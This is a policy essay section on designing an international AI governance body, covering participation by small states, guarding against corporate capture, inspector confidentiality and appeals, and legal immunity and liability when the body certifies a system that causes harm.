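At the founding of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country also needs experts to participate effectively. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, complains that rich countries write the standards and the tests, which makes it more expensive for others to comply and take part. Who writes a test matters more when it checks medical advice, which has to be safe in each patient's language, than when it checks whether a model can help build a weapon.

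Countries without frontier developers have more at stake in how companies use AI than in how they train it. Oweke argues that governments most need accountability and oversight when a system is deployed, because they have little influence over its development. An AI body could therefore give these countries a larger vote on rules for using AI and guarantee them access to the test results for any model sold in their market.

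Funding would help small states take part. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' capacity among the initiatives that Guterres announced in July. A fund that paid for independent technical advisers would make a small state less dependent on advice from a company or a powerful ally.

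### Keeping companies from taking control

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that a few companies, mostly American, had most of the safety expertise and computing power. They concluded that a UN institution should build consensus on norms and leave technical regulation to others. But a body may never develop its own expertise if it waits to have that expertise before regulating.

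Companies can influence an organization without having a vote in it. The research group InfluenceMap found in 2017 that 31 percent of the countries at a meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environmental committee had business interests in their delegations. An AI company could similarly lend engineers to a government that had none of its own. It could also donate computing power or hire the body's best inspectors.

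Chesterman and Hall want companies to be part of the conversation "but not owners of it." Forethought would let companies buy equity in its proposed AGI project but not vote. Hausenloy and Dennis propose international scrutiny of companies' safety plans and public forums where developers and regulators have to answer questions. Other safeguards could include compulsory contributions instead of donations, a public record of meetings with companies, and a waiting period before inspectors can work for a developer.

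Governments can have conflicts of interest too. In Forethought's plan, member states would earn a return on the AI whose release they approved. The IAEA has a milder form of this conflict because, under its statute, it must both promote nuclear energy and prevent its military use. Separating the inspectors from any joint laboratory would reduce the problem in an AI body.

### Secrecy and appeals

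Developers won't give inspectors access to their computers if the inspectors might reveal what they find. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forbids the agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from any government. But if the evidence stays secret, the public cannot tell a careful inspection from a superficial one. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to its board of member governments, which decides whether to publish them, so governments also control what everyone else learns.

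An AI body could publish its methods, conclusions and any dissenting opinions while keeping code and data confidential. Independent reviewers with access to the full record could check a sample of its decisions. These reviewers should come from several countries, because the US and Chinese governments may not trust the same people.

A company or country that loses a certificate also needs a way to appeal. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, so a company would depend on its government to bring one. The lack of an appeal caused trouble for the UN after the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom it suspected of financing terrorism. Kadi had no real chance to challenge the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European regulation that froze his assets, and the following year the Security Council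 created an ombudsperson to examine such cases. Courts might similarly refuse to enforce an AI body's order against a developer that had never had a hearing.

### If the body certifies a dangerous system

If an international AI body approved a medical chatbot after a careless test and the chatbot's advice injured a patient, immunity would probably protect the body from a lawsuit. For example, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but a federal appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The UN later apologized and promised a $400 million program, but raised only a small part of the money.

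Immunity is not always absolute. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over some commercial activities. Villagers in India had sued it over environmental damage that they blamed on a power plant it financed. Lower courts then dismissed the case because the important conduct had taken place in India. Testing a chatbot for safety looks more like regulation than commerce, so this exception would probably not help the patient.

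A private certifier has no such protection, but its liability can vary by country. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a French appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. If an AI body left testing to private assessors, victims could sue the assessors, but the outcome would be just as uncertain.

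There is a good argument for some immunity. Without it, a government that disliked an inspection could use its own courts to punish the inspectors, and claims from dozens of countries could bankrupt the body. The body might also refuse to approve useful systems for fear of lawsuits. But a treaty can protect inspectors from harassment and still let patients get compensation. It could waive immunity for careless certification up to an insured amount and name one court to hear the claims, or it could let patients claim from a fund without proving that the body was careless. In either case, the developer and deployer should remain liable, or a certificate would leave the patient with fewer companies to sue.
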